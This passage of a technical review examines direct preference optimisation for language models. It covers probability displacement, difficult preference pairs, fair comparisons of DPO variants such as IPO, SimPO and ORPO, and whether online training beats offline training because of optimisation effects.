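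Later work found displacement in other settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test data as well as training data. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for agents that use software tools. Checking whether correct responses had become more likely than under the reference model was the best way to choose a saved model, ahead of the margin and the accuracy on pairs.

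Small datasets allow displacement because most possible responses never appear in them. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step makes a response more likely if its true chance of winning is higher than the policy implies, but a response that is absent from the data provides no signal. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique solution when every possible response has some chance of appearing in the pairs. With only two responses per prompt, many policies have the same loss, and the network's shared parameters help determine which of them training reaches.

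*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a higher reward, the exact solution of that objective gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

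The figure of 37% is 1/e. A response with probability p contributes p · log(p/ref) to the KL divergence, and this term is smallest at p = ref/e. In the full KL divergence, other responses must gain the lost probability, and their terms rise by more than this one falls. A penalty that omits those responses doesn't include that rise, so it is smallest when p is 37% of ref.

This result shows only that the loss does not rule out the bad solution, not that ordinary DPO training reaches it. Pipano and colleagues propose a replacement penalty that is smallest when a response keeps its reference probability. On the TL;DR summarisation data, this penalty reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

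### Pairs that are too difficult

Displacement depends on how similar two responses are, but a pair can also be hard because the model cannot learn why one response is better. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a pair's difficulty by its learned step, the point in training after which β · m stays above 0.4 on that pair when it is held out from training. Over 40 runs, models learned the 300 tracked pairs in a consistent order, even with different training samples and random seeds.

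Computing the learned step for a whole dataset takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues used validation loss instead. They repeatedly split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. They took the average of three such losses as the pair's difficulty. This measure's correlation with the learned step was above 0.92 for each of four models.

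Dropping the hardest pairs helped all four models Gao and colleagues tested, on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, training on only the easiest half raised Mistral-7B's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. After a correction for response length, the win rates rose less, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama. The DPO baselines came from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of these gains. In Gao and colleagues' own comparisons, adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average.

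In tests on Mistral-7B, reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, so most of these labels were probably not wrong. Changing the learning rate did not help either. Among Qwen models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a small model's capacity.

DPO's weighting may make such pairs more harmful. Easy pairs lose weight as their margins grow, so later updates come mainly from difficult pairs. Xu and colleagues show that these updates can reduce the margins of pairs the model has already learned. They also tested DPO with a weaker push against rejected responses. On 50 difficult mathematics examples, accuracy was 97% with the push at half strength and 87% at three-quarters strength, while standard DPO ranged from 82% to 98% across three seeds. On an easier dataset,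 accuracy was 100% at every strength above zero.

A better optimiser may not help if the policy's capacity is the limit. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts by choosing each equally often, and its only parameter can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Suppose almost all the preference pairs compare the first response with the third. With β = 5 and unlimited accurate labels, perfect DPO training would change the probabilities to about 40%, 27% and 33%. The average reward would fall from 2 to 1.94, although RLHF could raise it by moving the parameter in the opposite direction.

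In such a model, the exact solution depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Dropping difficult pairs may therefore help by changing the solution, not just by making it easier to reach.

### Did training stop early, or was the target wrong?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, blame the reference term. They show that the exact RLHF solution makes the rejected response more likely than the preferred one whenever the reference model's margin against the preferred response exceeds the reward difference divided by β. This happens on the toy prompt with β = 2, where the target is p = 1/3, so the policy answers A twice as often as B although 80% of people prefer B.

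With accurate preference probabilities, DPO's loss on the toy prompt is also lowest at p = 1/3, and Chen and colleagues' formula gives the same solution for DPO and RLHF. The wrong ranking is therefore part of an objective gap that both methods share, contrary to Yang and colleagues' claim that the two optimise different objectives in such cases.

The reference model often ranks individual pairs wrongly. Yuan and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3-8B as reference models for UltraFeedback, and even the version already trained on preferences favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. But exact optimisation should correct many of these errors. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the ideal accuracy without length correction was at least 67% even at the least favourable β, while the models achieved only 40% to 42%.

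Yuan and colleagues tested the reference term directly by treating the reference model as neutral whenever it favoured the rejected response. They kept the data, starting model and training settings the same. The new policy ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, up from 55.9% with DPO, and beat the DPO model in 56% of comparisons.

The change also strengthened the training signal, so the gain could come from easier optimisation as well as a better target. For a pair with c = 20 and β = 0.1, the initial weight rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The exact solution of the modified objective ranks a pair correctly whenever a majority of judges prefer w, yet the trained model still ranked about 40% of the evaluation pairs wrongly. Some of those errors may be on pairs where the judges were closely divided and the recorded label differs from the majority view, but the reference term probably does not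 explain most of them. Because these were not training pairs, we cannot tell how much of the error comes from incomplete optimisation rather than limited data or model capacity.

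## Does the choice of loss function matter once methods are compared fairly?

Some of DPO's faults come from its loss function, so researchers have published dozens of replacements and usually reported that they beat DPO. When other groups tuned the methods with similar care, most of these advantages disappeared. One difference remained in several experiments, where losses that compare the two responses in a pair often did better than losses that score each response separately.

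### How the variants differ

DPO's loss on a pair is −log σ(βm), where m is how much training has increased the log-probability margin of the preferred response w over the rejected response l.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces the logistic function with a squared error:

IPO loss = (m − 1/(2β))²

If a pair has only one label, this loss is lowest at m = 1/(2β). If a share α of judges prefers w, IPO's exact solution is m = (2α − 1)/(2β). On the toy prompt with β = 1, this gives m = 0.3 and p = 0.25, whereas DPO's solution is p = 0.5.

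SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model and uses s(y), the average log-probability per token of a response y:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β · s(w) − β · s(l) − γ)

γ is the margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens counteracts a bias towards long responses but also changes the scale of β. In a 100-token response, SimPO with β = 2 multiplies each token's log-probability by 0.02, as DPO does with β = 0.02.

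ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so that one stage of training can do both jobs:

ORPO loss = −s(w) − λ · log σ(o(w) − o(l))

Here o(y) = log(q/(1 − q)), where q = e^(s(y)) is the typical probability of a token in y, and λ sets the weight of the preference term.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) trains on single responses labelled good or bad, so it does not need pairs. It compares each response's log ratio with a baseline. Several other variants train on pairs but give each response its own term in the loss. In ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), for example, the preference term is −log q(w) − log(1 − q(l)).

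### Why the original papers cannot settle the matter

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared its method with eight others by training a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measuring its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO scored 22.0%, DPO 18.2%, IPO 14.4%, KTO 14.2% and ORPO 12.2%. Meng, Xia and Chen report tuning every method thoroughly, and they found that many variants had no advantage over DPO. However, the inventors of a method usually know best which settings suit it, and they may search less widely for good settings for its rivals.

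Poor hyperparameter settings can easily hide or create a difference between losses. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models with the DPO loss and varied only the learning rate and beta. On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the best of 16 settings beat the worst by 295 Elo points, or a win rate of 84.5% in direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. Each setting had one training seed, so noise accounts for some of the range.

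Borrowing settings from another experiment is also risky. The setting that Mahadik and colleagues would have chosen on a 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of nine on the 4-billion-parameter model. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting for one preference dataset was the worst for another. On average, choosing by validation loss gave a model about halfway between the best and the worst. A paper that reuses DPO settings from earlier work may therefore be comparing its own well-tuned method with poorly tuned DPO.

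### Eight losses under one protocol

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares eight losses using the same two stages, SFT followed by preference training on a fixed set of pairs. ORPO and ASFT were designed to combine the stages and had no beta, so the researchers removed the SFT term from both losses and added a beta that multiplies o(y). Before they tuned the new beta, separating the stages raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4% on the same test.

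For most methods, they then tried at least six values of beta and up to four learning rates. The best values of beta in the Llama and Mistral experiments ranged from 0.003 to 0.05 for DPO, from 0.5 to 2 for SimPO, and from 0.00003 to 0.0005 for Cal-DPO, which adds squared-error terms to DPO's loss. These ranges don't overlap, so comparing all three methods at a single beta would have been unfair.

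Tuning β alone raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR summarisation by 43.4 points, from about 44% to 87.2%. The untuned score was not far above the SFT model's 35.6%, and the formula suggests why. At β = 1, the first part of ASFT's preference term is the SFT loss on the preferred response. The best β was 0.001, which gives the push against the rejected response nearly the same weight as the push towards the preferred one. Because β changes both the loss being minimised and the steps taken to minimise it, the gain could have come from a better objective or from better optimisation.

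The table gives each method's best result as a percentage. The TL;DR column shows win rates against reference summaries, the UltraFeedback columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Loss | Compares the pair? | TL;DR, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
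| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 24.0 |
| DPO | yes | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | yes | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | yes | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | yes | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | no | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | no | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | no | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | no | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

Most of the advantages reported in the original papers disappear when the methods are compared fairly. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ORPO was 10 points behind SimPO in Meng and colleagues' comparison but roughly level with it in the fairer one. The two experiments used the same datasets but slightly different versions of Llama 3, so the absolute scores are not strictly comparable. ORPO's small lead also depends on one lucky setting, since its three best settings averaged only 25.7%.

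The evidence on difficult pairs also relies on this DPO score. Gao and colleagues reached 24.9% by dropping the harder half of the data, and compared this with the 18.2% that Meng and colleagues reported for DPO. With careful tuning and all the data, DPO scored 26.8% on Llama 3.1, so better settings might have achieved much of the same gain without dropping any data.

### Comparing responses or scoring them separately

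At 3 billion parameters, losses that compare the two responses in a pair (pairwise losses) performed about as well as losses that score each response separately (pointwise losses). At 8 billion, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss, with an average lead of 5.1 points in length-corrected win rate.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this lead by comparing it with the differences produced by all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. The real division gave the largest difference, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. That is the smallest p-value the test can give, and it shows only that every method in one group scored higher than every method in the other. A much smaller lead, 1.4 points on another benchmark, ArenaHard, gave the same p-value at 3 billion parameters. The test also assumes that the eight methods are interchangeable before the results are known, although they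 were not a random sample of possible losses.

Other experiments provide better support. The groups also did not overlap on Mistral 7B, though at their closest they were no more than 0.6 percentage points apart. On the mathematics tests, the pairwise losses led by about 1.5 points with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the groups overlapped at 7 billion parameters.

The cleanest comparison kept the formula for scoring a response fixed and changed only whether the loss used the difference between two scores (pairwise) or each score alone (pointwise). With the scoring formula from the AlphaPO method, the pairwise loss achieved 31.6% on the 14-billion-parameter model and the pointwise loss 29.2%. With the formula from a DPO variant, the results were 28.4% and 27.5%. The pairwise loss was also ahead on the smaller model, but by only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

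Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to prompt-specific bias, the average score that a model gives to all the responses to one prompt. This average does not indicate which response is better. It has no effect on a pairwise loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores, but it does affect a pointwise loss. Suppose the preferred response w scores 3, the rejected response l scores 1, and the pointwise loss is −log σ(score of w) − log σ(−score of l). Lowering both scores by 2 would cut this loss from 1.36 to 0.63 without changing the ranking or the margin.

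They hypothesise that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to remove this bias, leaving less for learning difficult comparisons. On an easy task, a model has enough capacity for both, and on a very hard task it has too little to make much progress on either, so the difference appears on tasks of moderate difficulty.

They tested this with tiny neural networks and artificial data, averaging results over 1,000 seeds. Without prompt-specific bias, all the losses produced equally accurate response rankings at every network size. With the bias, accuracy overlapped across losses in a network with one hidden unit, pairwise losses gave higher accuracy with three, and this advantage disappeared above four. The results from trained language models partly fit this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter models trained with pairwise losses kept more of the bias, but the 3-billion-parameter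 results were mixed.

The artificial experiment fixed β at 1, which weakens this evidence because the language models trained with pointwise losses always did best with a smaller value. ASFT's best β on the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 0.1. At that value, if typical token probabilities are 0.5 in the preferred response and 0.4 in the rejected one, the upward and downward pushes on their scores are in the ratio 0.50 to 0.49, so they almost cancel and leave little pressure to change the average. With β = 1, the ratio would be 0.50 to 0.40. The mechanism may therefore be much weaker in the language models than in the small networks.

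Training for longer would help to test the explanation. If pointwise losses are merely slower to optimise, more steps should close the gap, and the cause would be optimisation. If the model lacks the capacity to satisfy them, the gap should remain, and the cause would be the objective.

### Twenty variants, five seeds

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other direct losses, with five seeds each. The task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the training problems.

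None of the 19 alternatives was significantly better than DPO, which solved 49.8% of the test problems. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li estimates that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size, and concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

A smaller comparison had a similar result. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO, KTO, ORPO and another variant, CPO, did not consistently beat DPO at generating product reviews in two Amazon categories.

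The losses may still differ by more than a point, even though there was no significant winner. ORPO solved 53.9% of the problems, 4.1 points more than DPO, with p = 0.013. Li required p to be below 0.0026, which is 0.05 divided by the 19 comparisons. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but makes real differences easier to miss. Without this correction, a 95% confidence interval for ORPO's gain, calculated from Li's means and standard deviations, runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Some of that gain is probably luck, since ORPO was the best of 19. It would also not be significant under a less strict correction that limits the share of false discoveries.

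Li's paper puts the chance of detecting a one-point difference at 80%, but the experiment would almost never have detected one. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. If another method varied as much, its true lead over DPO would have to be about 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold with five seeds each. Even with the ordinary threshold of 0.05, the lead would have to be about 4.6 points.

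The one-point estimate seems to come from earlier runs, in which DPO, IPO and KTO differed by 0.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 1.2 points at 1.5 billion. Those runs had a bug that gave every seed the same order of training data. After Li fixed it, the spread at 1.5 billion was 3.2 points. In the experiment with 20 losses, the methods that keep a reference model ranged from 45.8% to 53.6%.

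The bug also casts doubt on the statistics. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, yet every method's accuracy varied between seeds, so it is unclear how many of the 100 runs were independent. In three separate corrected runs, DPO's standard deviation was only 0.6. With so little noise, ORPO's lead would have been significant.

### Whether the shared settings were fair

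Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. The study used the same β for DPO, IPO and KTO. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5 for SimPO, and the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, gives the same typical range and a default of 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that β = 20 worked best for SimPO on mathematics with larger models from the same Qwen family.

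This setting changes the margin SimPO requires between the two scores. The difference s(w) − s(l) has to reach γ/β. With Li's settings, γ/β is 5, so a typical token of the preferred response would have to be 148 times as likely as one in the rejected response. With β = 2 and γ = 1, it would have to be only 1.6 times as likely.

Li's settings also make SimPO weight easy and hard pairs almost equally. If the preferred response leads by 1 in average log-probability, the pair has a weight of 0.60, and if it trails by 1, the weight is 0.65. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weights would be 0.27 and 0.95. SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence against it. The result does show that SimPO is hard to use without tuning, which is why *ξ-DPO* (2026) proposes a loss with a single setting.

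The training runs were also short. Li's configuration implies roughly 150 parameter updates per run, all at one learning rate. The comparison may therefore reflect how fast each loss changes the model as well as how good its exact solution is.

### The reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Li's other main result is that the ranking of methods depends on model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT was the best of five offline methods (54.4%) and SimPO the worst (38.7%). At 7 billion, SimPO was the best (85.8%), followed by DPO (83.9%), and SFT was the worst (76.4%).

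Li's 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without it and got similar results. Full training at 7 billion parameters required too much compute, so Li couldn't run the same comparison at that size, which would have settled the question.

The scoring rule explains much of SimPO's rise. Li's main figures count an answer only if it appears in the required format. Under a looser rule for finding the answer, SimPO scored 81.0% at 7 billion parameters, behind DPO (85.0%), IPO (83.1%) and KTO (82.5%). It therefore rose only from last place to fourth of five. SFT still fell from first to last, so part of the reversal does not depend on the format.

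Fixed settings may explain some of the rest. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of nine DPO settings by chat quality tended to reverse between models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and models of 4 billion or more. A loss that rises or falls in Li's ranking may therefore have had settings that suited only one model size. The 7-billion-parameter results also predate the seed correction and are in effect single runs.

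On MATH, a harder test, and on a group of general reasoning benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter models differed by only about half a point. They were all trained on GSM8K, so the small difference mostly shows that little of the training transferred. Some losses might still work better than others if developers trained models for those tasks.

### Data, algorithm and reward model

In an older study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the choice of algorithm with a developer's other decisions. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and measured its average score on 11 benchmarks. They concluded that preference data mattered most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for reinforcement learning.

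The SFT model scored 56.8. DPO training on 14 datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. The two lowest scores came from Chatbot Arena data, which made the model much less safe. Without those two scores, the range was 56.2 to 61.0. When PPO and DPO used the same labelled data, PPO did better on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (0.7 on average).

These figures support the ranking only loosely, because the range across 14 datasets will tend to be larger than the average difference between two algorithms. Better data can help by reducing label noise or by changing which responses the judge favours. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) likewise kept DPO training fixed and found that a small, carefully selected mixture of preference data beat larger individual datasets.

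The reward-model results bear more directly on optimisation. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion, the gain from best-of-16 sampling over the SFT model rose from 5.8 points to 10.3, while PPO's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. This may reflect an optimisation gap, with PPO failing to make full use of the better reward model. But best-of-16 chooses among the SFT model's own responses, where a reward model is likely to be more reliable, and the two comparisons use different sets of benchmarks.

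### What equal scores imply about optimisation

If losses with different exact solutions produce equally good models, the optimiser may be limiting all of the models, as the stalled optimiser did on the toy prompt. Zhang and Ranganath's conclusion about the importance of optimisation would then extend to direct methods. But equal scores can have other causes.

Tuning β may bring the losses' exact solutions closer together. On the toy prompt, IPO with β = 0.22 has the same solution as DPO with β = 1. If the losses perform equally well after a sweep finds the best β for each, that suggests the shape of the formula matters little once β is free to vary. The objective could still matter a lot, because β is part of it.

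Tuned losses can also train the model in almost the same way. At the start of training, the DPO and IPO gradients on each pair point in exactly the same direction, and the Adam optimiser removes most of the difference in step size. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the best values of beta were 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. With these values, when m reaches 100, the weight on a pair's gradient is still 85% of its initial value under DPO and 80% under IPO. Up to that point the two methods are nearly the same algorithm, so similar results are little evidence of how close either came to its own solution.

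The data could also limit all the methods. For each task, Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same fixed preference pairs to train models with each direct loss. If those pairs contain too little information to produce a better model, the scores would be close together even with a perfect optimiser.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by using a judge model's exact preferences, as Zhang and Ranganath did, and measuring how far each trained model is from the exact solution of its own loss. Neither Li nor Gorbatovski and colleagues measured that distance.

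## Is the advantage of online training an optimisation effect?

Changing DPO's loss function rarely gains a well-tuned model more than a few points, while changing where the training responses come from can gain 30. Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO but trains on newly labelled pairs from the current policy.

The evidence suggests that optimisation explains some of the advantage of online training, though no experiment has isolated its share. Online and offline training use the same loss, which suggests an optimisation effect. But new responses also change which policies the loss favours, and a reward model may learn more from a set of labels than a policy does, so these differences could also contribute.

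### The size of the advantage

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest parameters to the model that generated the responses. They never updated that model in offline training, updated it after every step in online training, and updated it after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online training. They also trained models online with GRPO.

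For chat prompts, a public reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect response. The offline runs used the same scoring, so better labels cannot explain the results. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from two judges, scores on ArenaHard, and accuracy on two mathematics tests, all in per cent.

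| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4o judge | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | – | – | – | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 | – | – |
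| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 38.8 |

(Two column headings in the paper's main chat results appear to be swapped. The figures here follow the labelling of its later results.)

With GPT-4 as the judge, offline DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 26 points, and online DPO added another 30. On Math500, the gains were 6 and 5 points. Semi-online DPO did nearly as well as online DPO on most tests, so the training responses don't have to come from the latest policy.

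The choice of loss mattered much less once training was online. DPO beat GRPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, but GRPO was 4 points ahead on ArenaHard, and the two were within a point on both mathematics tests. In further mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses, but none of these changes made a substantial difference. They think the SFT term was unnecessary because the preferred responses did not become much less likely during online training, whereas they often do in offline DPO.

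The 30-point gain may overstate the benefit of online sampling. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts and went through them about 47 times, so an offline run that reused its pairs could have overfitted them. Choosing the saved model with the best reward on other prompts would have reduced this risk but not eliminated it. Some runs also updated DPO's reference model along with the generating model, which weakens the KL penalty and so changes the objective. The online DPO model that improved so much on chat also fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on Math500, but there is no offline figure to compare this with.

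### A theorem that predicts no advantage

Online training generates new responses but collects no new human judgements. If a reward model was trained on a set of human labels, its scores for new responses contain no information about people's preferences beyond those labels and what the model had learned before. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore ask, in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, why using a reward model, rather than training directly on the labels, should help at all.

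They prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF gives the same policy as fitting one directly to the labels. Suppose that every reward model corresponds to a policy, with the reward of a response equal to its log-probability under that policy. The first stage of RLHF finds the reward r that best fits the labels. If the second stage uses an entropy bonus with a weight of one instead of the KL penalty, its optimum is the policy proportional to e^r. But r is already the log-probability of some policy, so e^r is that policy, and the second stage returns the same policy that direct fitting would have found.

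The result extends to RLHF and DPO with a reference model if the policy class also contains the best unrestricted solutions. It also holds for any number of labels.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the two methods therefore have the same objective gap and estimation gap, so any difference between the trained models must come from optimisation.

### An experiment with one loss

Swamy and colleagues tried to match the theorem's conditions with Pythia models on TL;DR summarisation. They used the DPO loss and the same settings for online and offline training, and trained the reward model on the same preference data as offline DPO. The reward model also started from the same SFT model, with one extra layer to output a score. For online training, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom ones as a pair.

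The table shows win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds. The figures come from the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

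With the same number of training steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes. Adding online training to an offline DPO model also beat a second offline pass, by 7 points at 1.4 billion parameters.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured a different advantage. Swamy and colleagues generated the responses before each round of training and did not refresh them during the round, which Lanchantin and colleagues would have called offline. The experiment by Swamy and colleagues shows the benefit of replacing a dataset's responses and labels with the model's own responses and a reward model's labels. The Llama experiment shows the further benefit of refreshing the responses as the policy changes.

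Swamy and colleagues then considered six explanations. The first is that online responses are valuable in themselves. They object that nobody has identified a mechanism for this, since the responses bring no new information. But this argument can't rule out an optimisation effect, because responses that add no information could still speed up learning, just as a student may learn faster from worked examples even if the axioms already imply every answer.

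### Coverage of the response space

A second explanation is that offline data cover too few of the responses a policy might give. In the earlier example, which had a poor third response C, a policy that answered C 60% of the time could still have the lowest possible DPO loss, because the pairs compared only A with B. If the pairs were sampled from that policy, 48% of them would compare C with A or B, and the judge would usually reject C.

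*The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need broader data coverage than online RLHF does. RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty applies to any response that has become too likely. DPO measures departure from the reference model only on the responses in its dataset. The paper's hybrid method, HyPO, keeps DPO's offline pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled samples from the policy. HyPO performs better than DPO, which suggests that online samples can help even without preference labels.

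Under the coverage account, the offline shortfall is part of the objective gap if the dataset's source never produces some responses, because even perfect optimisation on unlimited pairs can then lead to a bad policy. If the source produces those responses only rarely, more data would help, so the shortfall is part of the estimation gap.

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but doubt that it explains the whole advantage of online training. They cite earlier studies in which adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to DPO did not fully close the gap with online methods. They also note that SimPO performs well without a reference model, and that online methods win on some tasks where staying close to the reference matters little. Their last argument, that both arms of their own experiment used the same regulariser, is weaker because DPO's regulariser acts only on the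 training responses. The same formula can therefore control an online model better than an offline one, as the coverage account predicts.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested coverage more directly, by training T5 language models with the IPO loss on four preference datasets. A large preference model was used in place of human judges, and a smaller one, trained on the large model's labels, guided the online runs. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally had a higher win rate. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers tuned settings only for the offline runs.

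They then saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained a new model on those pairs in random order. On most datasets, the new model did little better than models trained offline in the ordinary way, even though its training data had the same responses and labels as the online run. This suggests that coverage doesn't fully explain the advantage of online training.

There were exceptions. On data from Chatbot Arena, the shuffled pairs brought offline training much closer to online performance. Offline training on the shuffled pairs also matched online training when Tang, Guo and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the preferred response in each pair. The shuffled runs' shortfall shrank considerably on two of three tasks as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Coverage may therefore explain more of online training's advantage in larger models than in the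 small ones they mainly studied.

Offline training barely improved on the SFT model when both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, even though those responses were far better than the SFT model's own. It worked better when at least one response came from close to the starting policy, because a policy learns little from comparing two responses that it would almost never give.

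### Is online training easier to optimise?

The shuffling experiment provides the best evidence for an optimisation effect. Replaying the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small hardware differences, while replaying them in random order gives a worse model. Both replays use the same pairs, so the order of the updates must matter. An optimiser that always found the best fit to the whole set would produce the same model in any order.

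That best fit might still differ from the policy the online run reached. A small policy cannot satisfy every pair, so a shuffled run has to compromise between early pairs, which compare weak responses, and later pairs, which compare good ones. An online run trains on the later pairs last. Limited capacity could therefore cause some of the order effect, which would also explain why the effect shrank in larger models.

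Shuffling reduced performance only when it made the order much more random. Semi-online training similarly tolerates slightly old responses.

Tang, Guo and colleagues also found that none of their policies, online or offline, could rank its own responses significantly better than chance. An optimal policy should raise the probability of its better responses relative to the SFT model, so they concluded that all their policies were probably far from optimal. If so, online training reduced the optimisation gap without removing it. The test would be less informative if a policy's responses were nearly equal in quality, because even a good ranking would be hard to detect.

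Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations for the advantage of online training, and argue against the third, that online training is easier to optimise. The online and offline arms used the same loss, settings and number of steps, so they expected optimisation to be equally imperfect in both. They also tested a refinement of this explanation, that redundant examples make a solution easier to find, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku puzzle easier even if the original clues already determine the answer. They nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, with sampled responses labelled by the reward model. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% at 1.4 billion parameters, and from 60.8% to 61.2% at 2.8 billion.

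This result counts against the idea that online DPO does better because it has more examples. We can infer little from it about whether offline DPO is harder to optimise, because the experiment added data only to the online arm. The first set of online responses may already have provided all the benefit that redundant examples could give.

Equal settings also do not guarantee equal progress. Online DPO compared the best of 25 responses with the worst, and such a large contrast could be easier to learn than the differences in a human preference dataset. A second pass raised offline DPO's win rate by 2.5 points, so the model had not learned all it could from the pairs in the first pass. Tripling the online data, by contrast, added only half a point.

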